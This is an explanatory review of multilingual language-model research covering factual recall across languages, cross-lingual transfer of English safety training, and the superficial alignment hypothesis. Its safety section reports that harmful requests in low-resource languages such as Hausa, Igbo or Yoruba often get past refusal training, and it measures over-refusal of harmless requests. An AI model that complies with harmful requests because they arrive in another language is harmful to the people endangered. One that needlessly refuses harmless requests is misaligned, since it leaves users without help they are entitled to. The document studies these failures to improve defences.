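In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 7B and a 560-million-parameter BLOOM model with questions that had short answers, such as a country's capital or continent. They used the logit lens to see how highly each layer ranked the correct answer, both in the language of the question and in English.

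In one example, Llama 2 was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada. Its middle layers pointed to "Ottawa", in English, but it answered "Toronto" in Chinese. On average, when the model answered wrongly, the correct answer still rose in the ranking through the middle layers, much as it did when the model answered correctly. Then, in the last few layers, a wrong word in the language of the question overtook it. On the three-stage account, the model finds the right answer in the shared middle stage and loses it while converting it to the target language.

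This doesn't show how common such losses are. Wang and colleagues studied cases in which the model was right in English but wrong in another language, so they didn't look at facts it had never learned. The facts they used are also well documented in many languages. If someone asks in Japanese who voices Brad Pitt in German, the failure may come earlier, because the model may never retrieve Tobias Meister's name in its middle layers. Goldman's hints fit this explanation, since naming the original language helped the model recall more.

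A model might also make little use of the shared stage in some languages. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, tested this on Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 with multiple-choice questions. They measured whether the intermediate layers gave more probability to the answer options in the prompt's language or to their English translations, and treated higher probability for the English options as a sign of using the shared space.

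Within each model, accuracy was generally lower in languages where the intermediate layers favored the prompt's language. On a translated version of MMLU, the correlations between this preference and accuracy for Qwen 2.5 were −0.6, −0.7 and −0.5 at 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, though the last was not statistically significant. On a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the correlation was −0.9 at all three sizes.

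These correlations don't establish a cause, because having little pretraining text in a language could lead to both low accuracy and separate internal states. So Lim and colleagues also intervened with steering vectors, computed from the model's states for the same questions in English and in each other language. Steering small models toward English made them more accurate, and steering them away made them less accurate. Larger models gained much less. For Qwen 2.5 32B, steering toward English could make answers agree more with the English ones while making them less accurate.

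Larger models also relied more on language-specific processing overall, yet they were more accurate than small ones. Leaving the shared space therefore seems to reduce accuracy most in small models, perhaps because large ones have enough capacity to store the same knowledge separately in several languages. This is only indirect evidence about factual recall, since the tests also require reading and reasoning. It also depends on the logit lens, which detected much more English than another method did in Bayazit's comparison.

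The two studies are compatible, because a model could fail either before or after the shared stage. In Gemma 2 9B, the states for Yoruba questions stayed apart from those for other languages throughout the network, so a Yoruba question may not reach knowledge that the model acquired in English. In the Ottawa example, the Chinese question reached that knowledge, but the model lost the answer after the shared stage.

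### What can tuning repair?

If a model finds the right answer but loses it in the last layers, training might correct the conversion without teaching new facts. Wang and colleagues tested this with a shortcut that skips the last layers. In Llama 2, the shortcut takes the state h from layer 30 of 32 and estimates the final state as Wh + b. They fitted W and b separately for each language, using 25 questions of each type that the model already answered correctly. For comparison, they tuned the models on 25 facts of each type in every language. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

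| Model | Original | After tuning | With the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 71.5 | 72.3 | 76.1 |
| BLOOM 560M | 43.2 | 31.7 | 51.7 |

The researchers fitted the shortcut only to questions the model already answered correctly, so the gains almost certainly come from facts it had already learned. For Llama 2, the shortcut removed 4.6 of 28.5 points of error, about a sixth. Some of the remaining errors may also be conversion failures that a simple formula can't correct, and others probably come from missing facts.

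Ordinary tuning hardly helped Llama 2 and made BLOOM much worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted. The tuning set had only 500 facts in each language, covering 20 types of fact, and the models went through it 20 times. Those 500 facts also made up about a fifth of the test, which should have favored tuning. The experiment shows that repeatedly tuning on a few hundred facts doesn't improve recall of others, but varied tuning data in the target language might still help.

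Chirkova and Nikoulina ran the closest test of varied data. Factual accuracy fell after they added translated instructions, but machine translation may have introduced errors of its own. In the *CCL-XCoT* experiments, by contrast, tuning reduced false statements. It worked best on the middle layers, which suggests that conversion in the last layers is not the only problem.

Prompts can recover a little of the lost knowledge. When Kang and Kim told Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to think in Chinese, its accuracy on the English versions of the Chinese questions rose from 61.2% to 64.4%, still well below the 71.7% it reached on the originals. They also report that applying the same idea during further pretraining made models less dependent on the language of the question, although they call this experiment preliminary.

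Better conversion or recall can't help with a fact that the model never learned. The developer would have to add each missing fact to the training data. Gemini 2.0 Pro couldn't answer over a third of ECLEKTIC's questions even in the original language, and ECLEKTIC covers only a few hundred of the subjects that have an article in just one language. Giving the model the relevant text along with the question takes much less work, and it worked for 94.3% of Goldman and colleagues' questions. They supplied the right article, but a real assistant would first have to find it, often by searching in a language other than the user's.

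## Does safety training in English protect users of other languages?

Safety training in English gives users of other languages some protection, but usually less than English speakers get. In low-resource languages it may give very little. The size of the gap depends partly on which behavior researchers measure. Most studies test whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Others test whether it avoids toxic text, such as insults and threats, when a prompt invites it. A safe model should also answer harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program. Researchers call refusing these requests over-refusal.

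*All Languages Matter* (2023) found that all four chat models it tested gave unsafe replies more often in every other language than in English. A model's safety in English was also a poor predictor of its safety in other languages. Llama 2's chat version was less safe than Vicuna, another open model, in English but safer in the other languages, perhaps because its base model was stronger.

### Harmful replies, refusals and nonsense

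A model may refuse few harmful requests in Igbo because it doesn't understand them. It may repeat them back or write nonsense instead of giving harmful help. Such a model would look unsafe if evaluators counted only refusals, and perfectly safe if they counted only harmful replies.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, avoided both mistakes by having GPT-4 sort replies into harmful, harmless (refusals) and irrelevant. Their following rate is the share of all replies that are relevant, and their harmful rate is the share of relevant replies that are harmful. If a model gives 20 harmful replies, 40 refusals and 40 irrelevant replies, its following rate is 60% and its harmful rate is 20/60, or 33%.

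One study gave GPT-4 the same harmful requests in nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages. In the high-resource languages, an average of nearly 100% of replies were relevant, meaning either a refusal or a harmful answer, and under 1% of the relevant replies were harmful. In the low-resource languages, which included Hausa, Igbo and Urdu, the averages were 74% and 30%. Out of 100 requests in a low-resource language, that is about 52 refusals, 22 harmful replies and 26 irrelevant ones. So roughly half of the replies that weren't refusals were failures to understand the request or respond sensibly, rather than harmful answers.

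These figures are approximate. A translation model produced the prompts and translated the replies back into English for judging, so some of the apparent nonsense may be the result of bad translation. Stronger models have also long since replaced GPT-4.

### English training reduces toxic text in many languages

The best evidence for transfer comes from work on reducing toxic text. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one text in each pair, here the non-toxic one, without a separate reward model.

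They then tested the models in 17 languages with prompts that were likely to draw out toxic text. Each model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens each for every prompt, and an automatic tool rated their toxicity. The table shows the percentage of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation.

| Model | Before English training | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6 | 6.3 |
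| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8 | 23.2 |

This is a strict measure, because a prompt counts even if only one of its 25 continuations is toxic. If every continuation had a 3% chance of being toxic, about 53% of prompts would count.

The larger models improved less, but probably not because of their size, since Li and colleagues updated all the weights of the two smallest models and under 2% of the weights of the 7B and 8B ones. For mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li and colleagues also found that the same neurons respond to toxic prompts in several languages and respond less after the training, which fits the shared representations described earlier.

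The training made the continuations somewhat less fluent by an automatic measure, and it made the largest models' continuations less varied. But BLOOM 7.1B's accuracy on three multiple-choice tests barely changed in the four languages that Li and colleagues checked.

The result doesn't show that refusals transfer equally well. To avoid toxic text, a model mainly has to become less likely to write certain kinds of words, but refusing a harmful request requires it to recognize what the user wants, even if the request contains no offensive language. The 17 languages were also limited to those the rating tool supports, which leaves out most low-resource languages.

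### Refusals transfer less reliably

Shen and colleagues tested whether more safety training could close the gap in refusals. They tuned Llama 2 7B on human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, machine-translated to cover five high-resource and five low-resource languages equally. The table compares supervised tuning on example replies, further reinforcement learning with a reward model, and Meta's chat version of Llama 2. All figures are percentages.

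| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised tuning | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's chat model | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

The base model was about equally unsafe in high-resource and low-resource languages, and the gap appeared during training. Supervised tuning lowered the rate of harmful responses by 20 points in high-resource languages but only 10 in low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning did worse in both groups. In low-resource languages, its reward model picked the better reply only 49% of the time, no better than chance, so it could hardly have given the model a useful training signal.

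Each language had the same safety examples, so a lack of them can't explain the gap. Bad translations might, but Shen and colleagues blame limited pretraining, which also seems to limit ordinary instruction following. When they repeated the supervised tuning on a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, the harmful rate fell by a further 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points.

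These experiments mostly used multilingual data. When Shen and colleagues tuned on one language at a time, training in a high-resource language reduced harmful replies only in high-resource languages, and training in a low-resource language didn't reduce them in either group.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested English-only training more directly in 12 European languages. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse, then used DPO to train these models to prefer refusals over harmful replies, with 2,889 pairs per language. The table shows the percentage of harmful test requests that got a harmful reply. The lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

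| Training languages | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Meta's original chat model | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

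Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough, and the 70B results support that conclusion. After training on all 12 languages, under 1% of requests in the lower-resource group received harmful replies, compared with 9.1% after English-only training. With English-only training, the rate was 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak.

But English training still removed nearly seven-eighths of the harmful replies in the lower-resource languages. The full set was also 12 times as large as the English one, so part of its advantage may come from having more data. For the 8B model, training only on English worked better in the lower-resource languages than training on all 12 languages, although Krasnodębska and colleagues describe the full set as best for both models.

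The choice of starting models probably favors transfer too. Meta had already trained both models to refuse harmful requests before other developers undid that training, so the English examples may have revived old behavior rather than taught something new. A base model, which has had no refusal training, might need more examples.

### Refusing safely in the wrong language

The 8B model's results were good, but after English-only training the share of its replies in the user's language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model almost always replied in the user's language, whichever kind of training it received.

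This may explain why English-only training appeared to work better on the smaller model. If the 8B model switches to English when it refuses, it can directly use what it learned from the English examples, whereas the 70B model has to refuse in Slovenian, which those examples did not include. Krasnodębska and colleagues report that forcing small models to stay in the user's language can make them less safe, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

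In the same study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave harmful replies to no more than 2% of requests in any of the 12 languages, but it nearly always refused with the same short English sentence. An English refusal still protects against harmful content, but it may not help the person who asked. For example, a Slovak speaker in distress who asks about self-harm needs a reply they can read.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time and found that safety training transferred well between related languages. For example, after training on Portuguese, the model gave harmful replies to 2.1% of requests in Spanish but 26.1% in Latvian. After training on Czech, it gave harmful replies to 3.9% of requests in Polish.

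Training in English protected Spanish and Polish better than training in a related language did, though, leaving harmful replies to only 0.4% of requests in Spanish and 2.0% in Polish. It even left fewer harmful replies in Latvian (6.2%) than training in Latvian did (8.1%). Some of this advantage may again come from replies in English. Training in Latvian also protected other languages poorly, leaving harmful replies to 35% of English requests.

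### African languages and harms in local terms

The European languages in that study all have far more text than many languages with millions of speakers. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that safety training usually weakens as it transfers from high-resource to low-resource languages. Most of the studies attribute this to uneven pretraining. African languages, where the problem may be worst, have especially few safety tests. People can exploit weak safety training in a language to obtain content that a model would refuse to give in English.

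One of the few benchmarks for African languages suggests that a fairly recent model refuses harmful requests much less often in those languages than in English. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala.

The percentages are very uncertain. Each language had only 14 requests, so one reply changes the result by 7 percentage points. A program detected refusals by looking for English phrases such as "can't help", so a refusal written entirely in Yoruba could count as compliance. It also counted very short replies as refusals and had no category for nonsensical replies. The English requests were blunt, while the others used local cultural settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. Faruna documents a harmful reply in each of the four African languages,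 which shows that failures happen but not how often.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of language from the effect of phrasing in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They took harmful English questions and produced two versions of each in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. One was a literal translation that native speakers had corrected, and the other expressed the same harm in local cultural terms.

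They looked mainly at internal states rather than replies. For each model with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they took its average state for harmful English questions and subtracted its average state for safe ones. Call this difference e. They calculated the same difference in another language, t, and measured how much of the English difference it retained:

100 × (t · e) / (e · e)

The dot product t · e is large when the two differences point in the same direction. A score of 100% would mean that harmful Hausa questions shift the model's state along the English "refusal direction" as far as harmful English ones do, and a score near 0% would mean that they hardly shift it along that direction.

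For literal translations, the score was below 9% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six of them. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27%. Native speakers also found Llama's refusals comparatively good in Swahili.

Local phrasing made little consistent difference. Llama's Swahili score was almost the same with either version, and other scores rose or fell slightly. So the main problem in these models seems to be the language itself, not unfamiliar cultural terms. The two versions also produced very similar internal states, partly because the method subtracts the same average for safe questions from both.

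The internal measure is only indirect evidence about replies. Oppong and colleagues also estimated the probability that a model would produce one of several standard refusals, which averaged about 1% for both versions. But a model can refuse in other words, or fail to write anything coherent. Amharic replies often contained corrupted text, which suggests a more basic problem with the language, separate from safety.

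Rephrasing known harms also doesn't test for harms that English benchmarks leave out. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which gpt-oss-20b, which did so well in the European tests, described toxic local products as safe when asked in Hausa. More refusal training in English is unlikely to correct this, because the model first has to know that the products are toxic.

### Is safety more fragile than ordinary instruction following?

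Safety training appears to transfer less well than instruction following partly because its tests are harsher. Most of the encouraging results on instruction following cover languages such as Spanish, French and Russian, while researchers deliberately chose languages with little data for many safety studies. Safety is also held to a higher standard. If an assistant gave useful replies to 91% of requests in Slovenian, cross-lingual transfer would look successful, but an assistant that refused 91% of harmful requests and helped with the rest would look unsafe.

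Shen and colleagues' results for Meta's chat model suggest that safety carried over to low-resource languages better than the ability to give a relevant reply. Compared with the base model, the chat model's harmful rate fell by 23.4 points in low-resource languages, a little over half of the 41.8-point fall in high-resource ones. Its following rate rose by 12.0 points in low-resource languages, only about a fifth of the 57.8-point rise in high-resource ones. The comparison is rough because Meta didn't disclose the languages of its safety data and the following rate covers only harmful requests.

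Some evidence also suggests a weakness specific to safety. GPT-4's rate of harmful replies was far higher in low-resource languages, even though that rate excludes irrelevant replies. It must have understood those requests well enough to answer on topic, yet it refused fewer of them. Oppong and colleagues describe a similar case in which Mistral answered a harmful question in fluent Swahili.

Better instruction following can also make a model less safe, because a model that doesn't understand a request can't do much harm by answering it. If tuning teaches the model to understand more requests but not to refuse the harmful ones, it becomes both more useful and more dangerous. For Llama 2 in low-resource languages, multiplying the harmful rate by the rate of relevant replies suggests that about 20% of the base model's replies were harmful, compared with 21% of the chat model's. The chat model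 had a lower harmful rate, but its higher rate of relevant replies almost exactly offset this.

So harsher testing explains a good part of the contrast, but probably not all of it. None of these studies runs a fair test, which would mean tuning one base model on English examples of both kinds and comparing the gains in the same languages.

### What narrows the gap?

Training on refusals in many languages is the most obvious remedy. It worked well for the 70B model in Europe, and Krasnodębska and colleagues found almost no loss on a general knowledge test. Where the available data is poor, quality may matter more than quantity. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi experiment in which 40,000 carefully translated and filtered examples matched or beat 200,000 unfiltered ones. Another project generated safety data with local cultural content in nine languages. A safety classifier trained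 on that data did better in languages other than English than classifiers trained on translated data.

Training a model on refusals copied from a stronger model can make it less safe. In one experiment in the review, unfiltered training on replies from OpenAI's o1-mini made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, by up to 16.6 points. The researchers blamed replies that neither clearly refused nor clearly helped, and removing these reduced the effect. Tuning a safe model on a new language can also weaken its safety, even if the new data is harmless, so developers who adapt a model for Hausa speakers need to retest its refusals.

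Developers can also translate text into English before checking it. The review cites evidence that this detects toxic text better than multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. The method depends on a good translator, and a translation can lose the local meaning that makes something harmful.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, tried to strengthen the safety mechanisms that languages already share. They looked for neurons that mattered when a model refused harmful requests but not when it answered ordinary ones. They then linked those in neighboring layers that were active together or affected one another, and called these links safety pathways. Some of the English pathways also appeared in other languages. Disabling these shared pathways made the models much less safe in those languages, while disabling random ones had little effect.

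Miao and colleagues then trained the models on harmful requests and refusals in English and other languages, updating only the English safety pathways, which contain under 1% of the weights. On one test, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful reply from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 48.6% to 1.4% in Swahili and from 40.1% to 2.1% in Bengali. On a second test, it fell from 37.8% to 5.7% in Swahili and from 49.5% to 10.8% in Bengali.

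Much of the improvement may come from the multilingual data. Ordinary LoRA training did nearly as well as the targeted method on two models. On the second test, it averaged 2.5% harmful replies for Gemma 2 9B and 5.9% for Llama 3.1, compared with 2.5% and 5.0% for the targeted method. The targeted method did far better only on Qwen3 8B, for which the study gives conflicting baseline figures.

With the targeted method, English data alone also achieved most of the reduction that multilingual data did. For Gemma, it lowered the average on the second test from 12.3% to 3.9%, compared with 2.3% for the multilingual data. In a separate experiment, Miao and colleagues left out one language at a time. Harmful replies in the omitted languages, which included Korean, Bengali and Nepali, fell from an average of 10.1% to 3.9%. The transfer came from several languages rather than from English alone, and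 Gemma had already had safety training, but the result suggests that developers can reduce harmful replies in a language without training on refusals in that language.

A model could achieve all these gains by refusing too much, so Miao and colleagues also tested for over-refusal with XSTest, an English set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Needless refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3. Miao and colleagues describe refusals as remaining low, which is fair in absolute terms, though Qwen3's rate more than tripled.

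They also measured refusal rates on exam questions in several languages, which stayed below 0.6% for all three models. But few exam questions sound dangerous, so this test is easy to pass. A Swahili speaker who asks how much of a medicine is safe to take could still get a needless refusal that neither test would detect.

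## Does the transfer show that tuning mainly unlocks abilities learned in pretraining?

The transfer shows that a model's command of other languages comes from pretraining, but it doesn't by itself show that the ability to follow instructions does too. Other evidence suggests that much of that ability is present before tuning. Researchers still disagree about how much tuning adds, partly because they measure it in different ways.

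### The hypothesis and the argument from transfer

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the claim the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. "Alignment" here means all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, not just safety training. If the hypothesis is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

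To test this, they tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of the first Llama on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. Human raters judged its replies at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of 300 prompts. The raters also tended to prefer its replies to those of the same base model tuned on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. These results support the prediction about small tuning sets more than the hypothesis itself, because 1,000 examples might also be enough to teach a model something new if it is simple.

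Cross-lingual transfer seems to offer stronger support. If a model follows Russian requests after tuning on data that contains no Russian, it must have learned Russian in pretraining. It may also have learned to follow instructions in pretraining, with the English examples only bringing this out, but that doesn't necessarily follow.

Transfer doesn't show that tuning mainly unlocks abilities learned in pretraining, because abilities created by tuning would transfer in the same way. On the three-stage account, a Russian request and its English translation lead to nearly the same internal state in the middle layers. If English tuning taught those layers an entirely new skill, such as planning a reply that meets three conditions at once, the skill would work in Russian too.

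Three kinds of evidence can help separate these possibilities:

- If a base model follows instructions after seeing a few examples in its prompt, it probably already had the ability, because its weights haven't changed.
- If tuning on a few dozen examples is enough, there was little room to teach anything complicated.
- If tuning also works for a skill or language missing from the pretraining data, it must be teaching something new.

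### Base models with examples in the prompt

Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and EuroLLM 9B, a model for European languages, in English, Spanish and French. For Basque, they used Latxa 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to that language. The base models received either the request alone or the request preceded by a general instruction and three sample exchanges in the same language. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and depth.

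| Average rating | Base model, request only | Base model, three examples | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.62 | 4.06 | 4.45 |
| Spanish and French | 3.14 | 3.94 | 4.45 |
| Basque | 2.98 | 3.99 | 4.57 |

The row for Spanish and French is calculated from averages over all three languages. The study's text gives 4.27 for English instead of 4.06, but 4.27 is EuroLLM's score alone.

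Three examples closed between half and two-thirds of the gap between the base models and the tuned ones, and the share was no smaller in Basque than in English. The base models must therefore have already been able to do much of what people usually credit to instruction tuning, in several languages. The examples also brought language consistency in Basque almost level with the tuned model's (4.89 compared with 4.93). Depth lagged most, at 3.55 compared with 4.44, which may partly reflect style, since a model that has seen three short answers may write another short one.

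Ponce and Etchegoyhen conclude that prompting falls further behind tuning outside English. That pattern comes entirely from EuroLLM, whose gap between prompting and tuning was 0.02 points in English, 0.36 in Spanish and 0.32 in French. Llama's gap was slightly larger in English (0.76) than in Spanish (0.68) or French (0.70). Unlike EuroLLM's tuned version, Llama's had also been through preference training, which could explain why its gaps were larger.

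Three examples may not bring out everything a model can do, so the remaining gap doesn't prove that tuning added an ability. With 12 examples, Llama's gap fell to 0.48 in English and 0.37 in Spanish, and EuroLLM's base model slightly overtook its tuned version in English. But 24 examples made performance much worse in several tests, so longer prompts aren't a reliable way to find the limit of what a model can do.

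These experiments don't test transfer from English, because the examples were in the same language as the request. The pretraining data of recent base models may also include many conversations with chatbots. Learning from these would still count as pretraining under the hypothesis, but the models would already have been trained on text similar to instruction tuning data.

### How few translation examples are enough?

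Translation is a useful test because researchers can count both the examples and the language pairs they cover. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on sets of 16 to about 75,000 translated sentences. They tested it in 11 directions, such as English to Czech, and scored the output with COMET, which automatically rates translation quality from 0 to 100.

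When tuned on 32 examples, three or four per translation direction, the model matched or beat three general-purpose chat models, including Meta's chat version of Llama 2. Increasing the set to 1,024 examples added an average of 2 points, and using all 75,000 added only another 0.5. Three or four examples are too few to teach a model to translate between English and Japanese, so it must have acquired most of this ability in pretraining.

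With one or three examples in its prompt, the base Llama 2 model translated worse than Meta's chat version, but tuning it on a few dozen examples was enough for it to catch up. This is further evidence that prompting can understate a base model's abilities.

Tuning on one translation direction was often enough to improve others. After tuning on 1,024 examples of German to English or Chinese to English, the model's score for translating each tested language into English was at least 98.6% of its score after tuning on all directions. Tuning on German to French also worked well for English to Chinese. But tuning only on translation into English made translation out of English much worse. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model learned the task as writing in English, much as English-only tuning can lead a chat model to reply in English.

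Tuning did much less for Icelandic and Hausa, which are largely missing from Llama 2's pretraining data. Training on 1,024 examples in either language improved the model's translations only modestly. It wrote words in the right language but often got the meaning wrong, as the hypothesis predicts. This shows that 1,024 examples can't replace pretraining, but that is very little data for learning a language, so the result doesn't rule out that more tuning could.

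Another experiment suggests how a newly taught habit could spread. The researchers replaced the German side of the English-to-German examples with word-by-word translations. The tuned model then translated word by word in other directions too, producing lines such as "The find I honestly said very annoying" from German. It did the same from Chinese, a language absent from those tuning examples. A supporter of the hypothesis could answer that the pretraining data already included word-by-word translations from textbooks. But the result confirms that a behavior can spread to other languages whether or not it is wanted, so its spread is weak evidence of whether it came from pretraining or tuning.

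Small tuning sets don't always work. Shaham and colleagues got most of their multilingual benefit from 40 non-English examples, but Chirkova and Nikoulina's Llama 2 did badly outside English after tuning on 1,000 English ones. This is evidence against the idea that any small, good set is enough. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis that tuning mainly unlocks abilities learned in pretraining, because the model did much better after tuning on 15,000 English examples, and the additional English can't have taught it Russian. The small set more likely damaged an ability the model already had, or failed to bring it out.

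### Does the hypothesis fail for mid-sized models?

Weber, Thellmann and colleagues (2024) reach a more critical conclusion in *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning*. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data was only about 42% English, and Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model that uses only part of its network for each token. They tested the models on 80 two-part conversations in each of five languages (English, German, French, Italian and Spanish), and GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 10.

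They used three kinds of tuning set:

- the LIMA examples and their translations, 1,030 per language
- Bactrian-X, with about 64,000 translated instructions per language and answers written by GPT-3.5
- a random sample of Bactrian-X, cut down to the size of the LIMA set

Tuning on all five languages in parallel usually gave better average scores than tuning on one. The largest gain was 0.99 points (reported as 9.9%), for five-language Bactrian-X over the Italian version alone. But the five-language set was five times as large. With the total size held constant by dividing the examples among the languages, Mixtral still usually improved, while the results for the 7B model were mixed.

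Weber and colleagues conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis doesn't hold for their 7B model, because it did better after tuning on Bactrian-X than on the translated LIMA examples. But the small Bactrian-X sample also beat LIMA with the same number of examples, so the size of the tuning set can't explain that difference. The GPT-3.5 answers in Bactrian-X may have suited the model, or the judge, better than LIMA's answers from web forums.

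A fairer comparison is between the full Bactrian-X and its small sample. The full version gave better results overall, with a roughly similar pattern of scores. So more data helped the 7B model, which counts against a strict claim that 1,000 examples are enough. But the additional examples may have made existing capabilities more reliable rather than taught new ones.

Their suggestion that the hypothesis fits Mixtral better is less well supported. Mixtral scored well after tuning on small sets, but the researchers never tuned it on the full Bactrian-X because of the cost, and that larger set might have improved it too. They also scored each model only once per language.

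While preparing the translations, they found that 12 of the LIMA examples were not in English. Models tuned on LIMA therefore weren't tuned on English alone, which makes Chirkova and Nikoulina's poor results in Russian a little more surprising.

### Improving other languages without teaching answers in them

If an ability is already present, developers should be able to improve replies without showing the model better ones. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LENS*, tried this on chat models from Meta. They first used 300 examples per language to divide the models' internal states into a part that languages share and a part that differs between them. Then they trained the last layers on 200 translated examples per language with three aims:

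- move the shared part of a Chinese prompt's state closer to that of its English translation
- move the language-specific part further from English
- keep the states for English prompts where they were

The training compared internal states and didn't reward the model for producing any particular answer. On open-ended requests, Llama 3 8B's average score in Chinese rose from 2.72 to 5.77 out of 10. The share of its replies in Chinese rose from 44% to 98%, which probably explains much of the gain. Llama 3.1 8B is a better test because its share of Chinese replies stayed at 94%, and its score rose from 5.38 to 5.96. Ordinary tuning on a larger set of instructions and answers instead lowered its score to 4.18.

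Meta had already tuned both models extensively, so the experiment can't show that their abilities came from pretraining rather than from Meta's tuning. A gain of 0.58 on 80 questions could also be partly chance. But the experiment suggests that a model can give better Chinese answers without learning from examples of them.

Zhao and colleagues also found that separating the language-specific parts improved Chinese more than bringing the shared parts together. This suggests that English tuning has limits even if the hypothesis is true. If tuning mainly teaches format, English examples teach English formats, and a good Japanese email follows different conventions from a good English one. None of these experiments tested such conventions directly.

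Tuning in a language other than English can also have mostly general effects. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) tuned seven models on 4,800 reading questions in Arabic dialects, each answered with a single digit from 1 to 4. They then tested the models on three languages related to Arabic (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and three unrelated ones (Japanese, Korean and French). The table gives average accuracy in percent for four of the models.

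| Model | Related, before | Related, after | Unrelated, before | Unrelated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34.3 | 70.0 | 56.3 | 87.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 40.7 | 71.3 | 76.3 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.3 | 88.0 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 65.3 | 66.7 | 86.7 | 87.0 |

OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models improved greatly both in languages related to Arabic and in the others, while models that already did well hardly changed. After accounting for accuracy before tuning, the related languages gained about 8 points less than the others. Tuning on Arabic therefore seems to have helped the models learn how to handle the test rather than anything particular to related languages.

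The models that gained most from tuning gained about as much without it when they reasoned before answering. They must already have been able to answer many of the questions but failed when they had to give a digit immediately. This is good evidence that the tuning brought out an existing ability. It is weaker evidence that the ability came from pretraining, because OpenAI had already trained these models as assistants. With 100 questions per language, small differences are unreliable.

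Correcting the format didn't remove the differences between languages. GPT-OSS-120B reached 91% in French but only 52% in Amharic.

### Measuring how much information tuning adds

Much of the dispute arises because the hypothesis is vague about what counts as a capability and where format ends and skill begins. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing these terms with a length in bits.

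Let T be a task, such as translating English into French, and δ the score a program must reach on it. The task's complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. If the program can also use a model's weights, θ, for free, the complexity becomes:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

A program that translates from scratch would have to contain a great deal of French, while one that can use a pretrained model may need only a short prompt. In this framework, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks require a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

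Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the researchers built short ones that contained a compressed prompt, a compressed set of training examples with instructions to tune on them, or a small set of added weights. The length of each working program is an upper limit on the true complexity, since a shorter one may exist.

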